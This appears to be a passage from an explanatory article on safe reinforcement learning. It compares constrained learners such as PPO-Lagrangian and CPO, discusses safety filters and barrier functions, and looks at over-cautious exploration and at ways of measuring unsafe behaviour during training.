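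A run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025. The cost rate, unlike a total, can be compared between runs of somewhat different lengths.

They tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without an adjustable fine for costs. (The versions with the fine have "Lagrangian" in their names.) They also tested CPO, the older method that CSC was later compared with. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1:

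| Learner | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The penalty brought costs close to the limit, but the learners lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. A robot that used PPO's final policy in a quarter of episodes and stood still in the rest would keep about a quarter of the reward and incur about a quarter of the cost. PPO-Lagrangian did hardly better than this, so weak algorithms may explain much of the reward lost in 2019.

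The loss of reward also varied greatly between tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's reward on level 1 and 15% on level 2. With the point robot, it earned 57% of PPO's reward at 27% of PPO's cost rate. With Doggo, neither Lagrangian learner earned more than about 5% of PPO's reward, although PPO learned to walk and complete the tasks. Every learner trained for a fixed number of steps, so these results don't show whether Doggo would have learned to walk safely with more.

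Recent results suggest that the problem remains hard. *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark of the same kind, has eight environments and again sets a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods from 2019, was the only baseline to meet every limit on levels 2 and 3. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a car that had to press buttons still had an average cost of about 70 after a 76% reduction. That learner's problem was harder, though, because it had to infer the constraints from demonstrations.

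Some researchers now test more than one limit. For example, *SGPC* (2026) uses limits of 25, 15 and 5 in eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. This measures the effect of caution on reward better than comparing one limit with none, provided the learners train long enough for their rewards to level off.

### When caution speeds learning up

Accidents take time too. Suppose each push takes a minute, and a technician needs two minutes to stand a toppled block back up. If the arm topples half of its blocks, 100 episodes take 200 minutes. If it topples 5%, they take 110 minutes. The safer arm can therefore use about 80% more episodes and still finish at the same time.

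Caution can speed up learning even in simulation, where resets are instant, because an accident usually ends the episode. If a block falls at step 20 of a 500-step episode, the arm loses 480 steps of experience. Srinivasan and colleagues saw this effect with SQRL. The learner without a safety critic kept trying new policies that failed early, and its reward repeatedly dropped. SQRL avoided most of these failures and learned faster and more steadily. The advantage is largest when there are no resets at all. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation, the safe Mars rover explored more than the ordinary one, which got stuck in a crater.

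A safety filter can also teach the learner something. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, start from a *control barrier function*, a formula that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For the block, it could be the number of degrees left before the balance point. At each step, the filter changes the proposed action as little as possible so that

safety margin after the step ≥ ρ × safety margin now

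where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, a block with 20 degrees left may tilt by at most 2 degrees in the next step, and a block with 5 degrees left by at most half a degree. The learner can approach the edge but not cross it. The reward also includes a term that favours actions the filter doesn't need to correct.

Yang, Werner and colleagues report that this made training converge faster. They argue that collisions are often so rare that an ordinary learner seldom experiences the consequences of an unsafe action, while the extra reward term gives a learner information at every step. Their humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, trained in simulation and then climbed real stairs without the filter.

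This experiment is good evidence that safety measures don't have to slow training, but the comparison isn't quite even, because engineers wrote the barrier function by hand and so gave the filtered learner knowledge that an ordinary learner lacks. The faster convergence may come more from that knowledge than from caution. The training also took place in simulation, so the experiment didn't test how many real accidents the filter would prevent.

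Filters can also be too strict. Yang, Werner and colleagues warn that a filter alone may limit exploration so much that a humanoid never discovers new or more efficient movements. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, the learner eventually performs as well as one trained directly under the same hard constraints. But the proof doesn't cover how quickly the learner reaches that performance. It also compares two safe learners, so it doesn't rule out a gap between safe and unconstrained learners.

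### Regions the learner never enters

A learner can also lose reward by being cautious about things that are not dangerous. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, argue that heavy penalties for early violations can leave a learner stuck with a mediocre policy and keep it away from risky areas with high rewards. If the arm's first few pushes near the top of the block topple it, the arm may never push at that height again, even though a gentler push there would have worked.

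As a remedy, Mani and colleagues teach the learner how safe each state is and add this information to what it observes, so that it can tell a dangerous state from a safe one that resembles it. They report higher task performance and fewer violations during training. If a method improves both, at least part of the earlier loss in performance came from a mistake in learning rather than from the safety limit.

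*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates this kind of loss with a small task. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and receives more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The best safe position is in a corridor on the far left, so the agent has to go all the way around the zone. On the version called level 1, an agent trained with a method that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes ended up in a safe position elsewhere. Its average return was −18.1, while the best possible is between −11 and −12. Only one of the five methods got the agent into the corridor without exceeding the cost limit, and none did on the two hardest versions, which add dead ends.

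More training doesn't help an agent that has stopped exploring. If a dangerous region completely surrounds the better one, as with the quick tap that SafeOpt can never reach, even an agent that keeps exploring can't get there by safe steps.

### Measuring safety during training

To judge whether caution is worth its price, researchers also have to measure how much safety it provides. The cost of the final policy leaves out everything that happened during training. The cost rate includes it, but treats 50 unsafe steps in a row like 50 separate ones. Eckel and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. They calculate it as follows:

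1. For each episode, divide the longest unsafe run by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the worst 10% of batches, separately for the first, middle and last third of training.

The same learners can rank differently on the three measures. The table shows results from a Safety Gymnasium task in which a point robot circles inside a bounded area, with a cost limit of 25. SAC is another standard learning algorithm, and SAC-LB replaces the adjustable fine with a smoothed barrier penalty.

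| Learner | Final cost | Cost rate | Longest unsafe run, first third | Longest unsafe run, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 13 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| SAC-LB | 120 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 182 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

SAC-Lagrangian has the worst final cost and cost rate, but the shortest runs of unsafe steps in the last third of training. It spent a third of all its steps in unsafe states, but apparently left them quickly each time.

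Part of the contrast with TRPO-Lagrangian that Eckel and colleagues emphasise may come from how they calculate the measure. In this task, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collect 20 episodes per batch, and the SAC methods collect one. Suppose 1% of episodes have an unsafe run that covers 80% of the episode, and the rest have one that covers 10%. With one episode per batch, the worst tenth of batches averages 0.17. With 20 per batch, about 18% of batches contain a bad episode, so the worst tenth averages 0.80. Two equally safe learners would therefore get very different scores. SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB both collect one episode per batch, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the measures still give conflicting results.

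The best measure depends on the harm. If a motor overheats after 30 seconds in a forbidden state, one long run is much worse than many short ones. With fragile vases, many short contacts may be worse, because 50 steps against one vase break only that vase, while 50 separate touches could break 50.

Cost per episode can also mislead when accidents end episodes early. In a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were much shorter, and it was unsafe for a larger share of their length.
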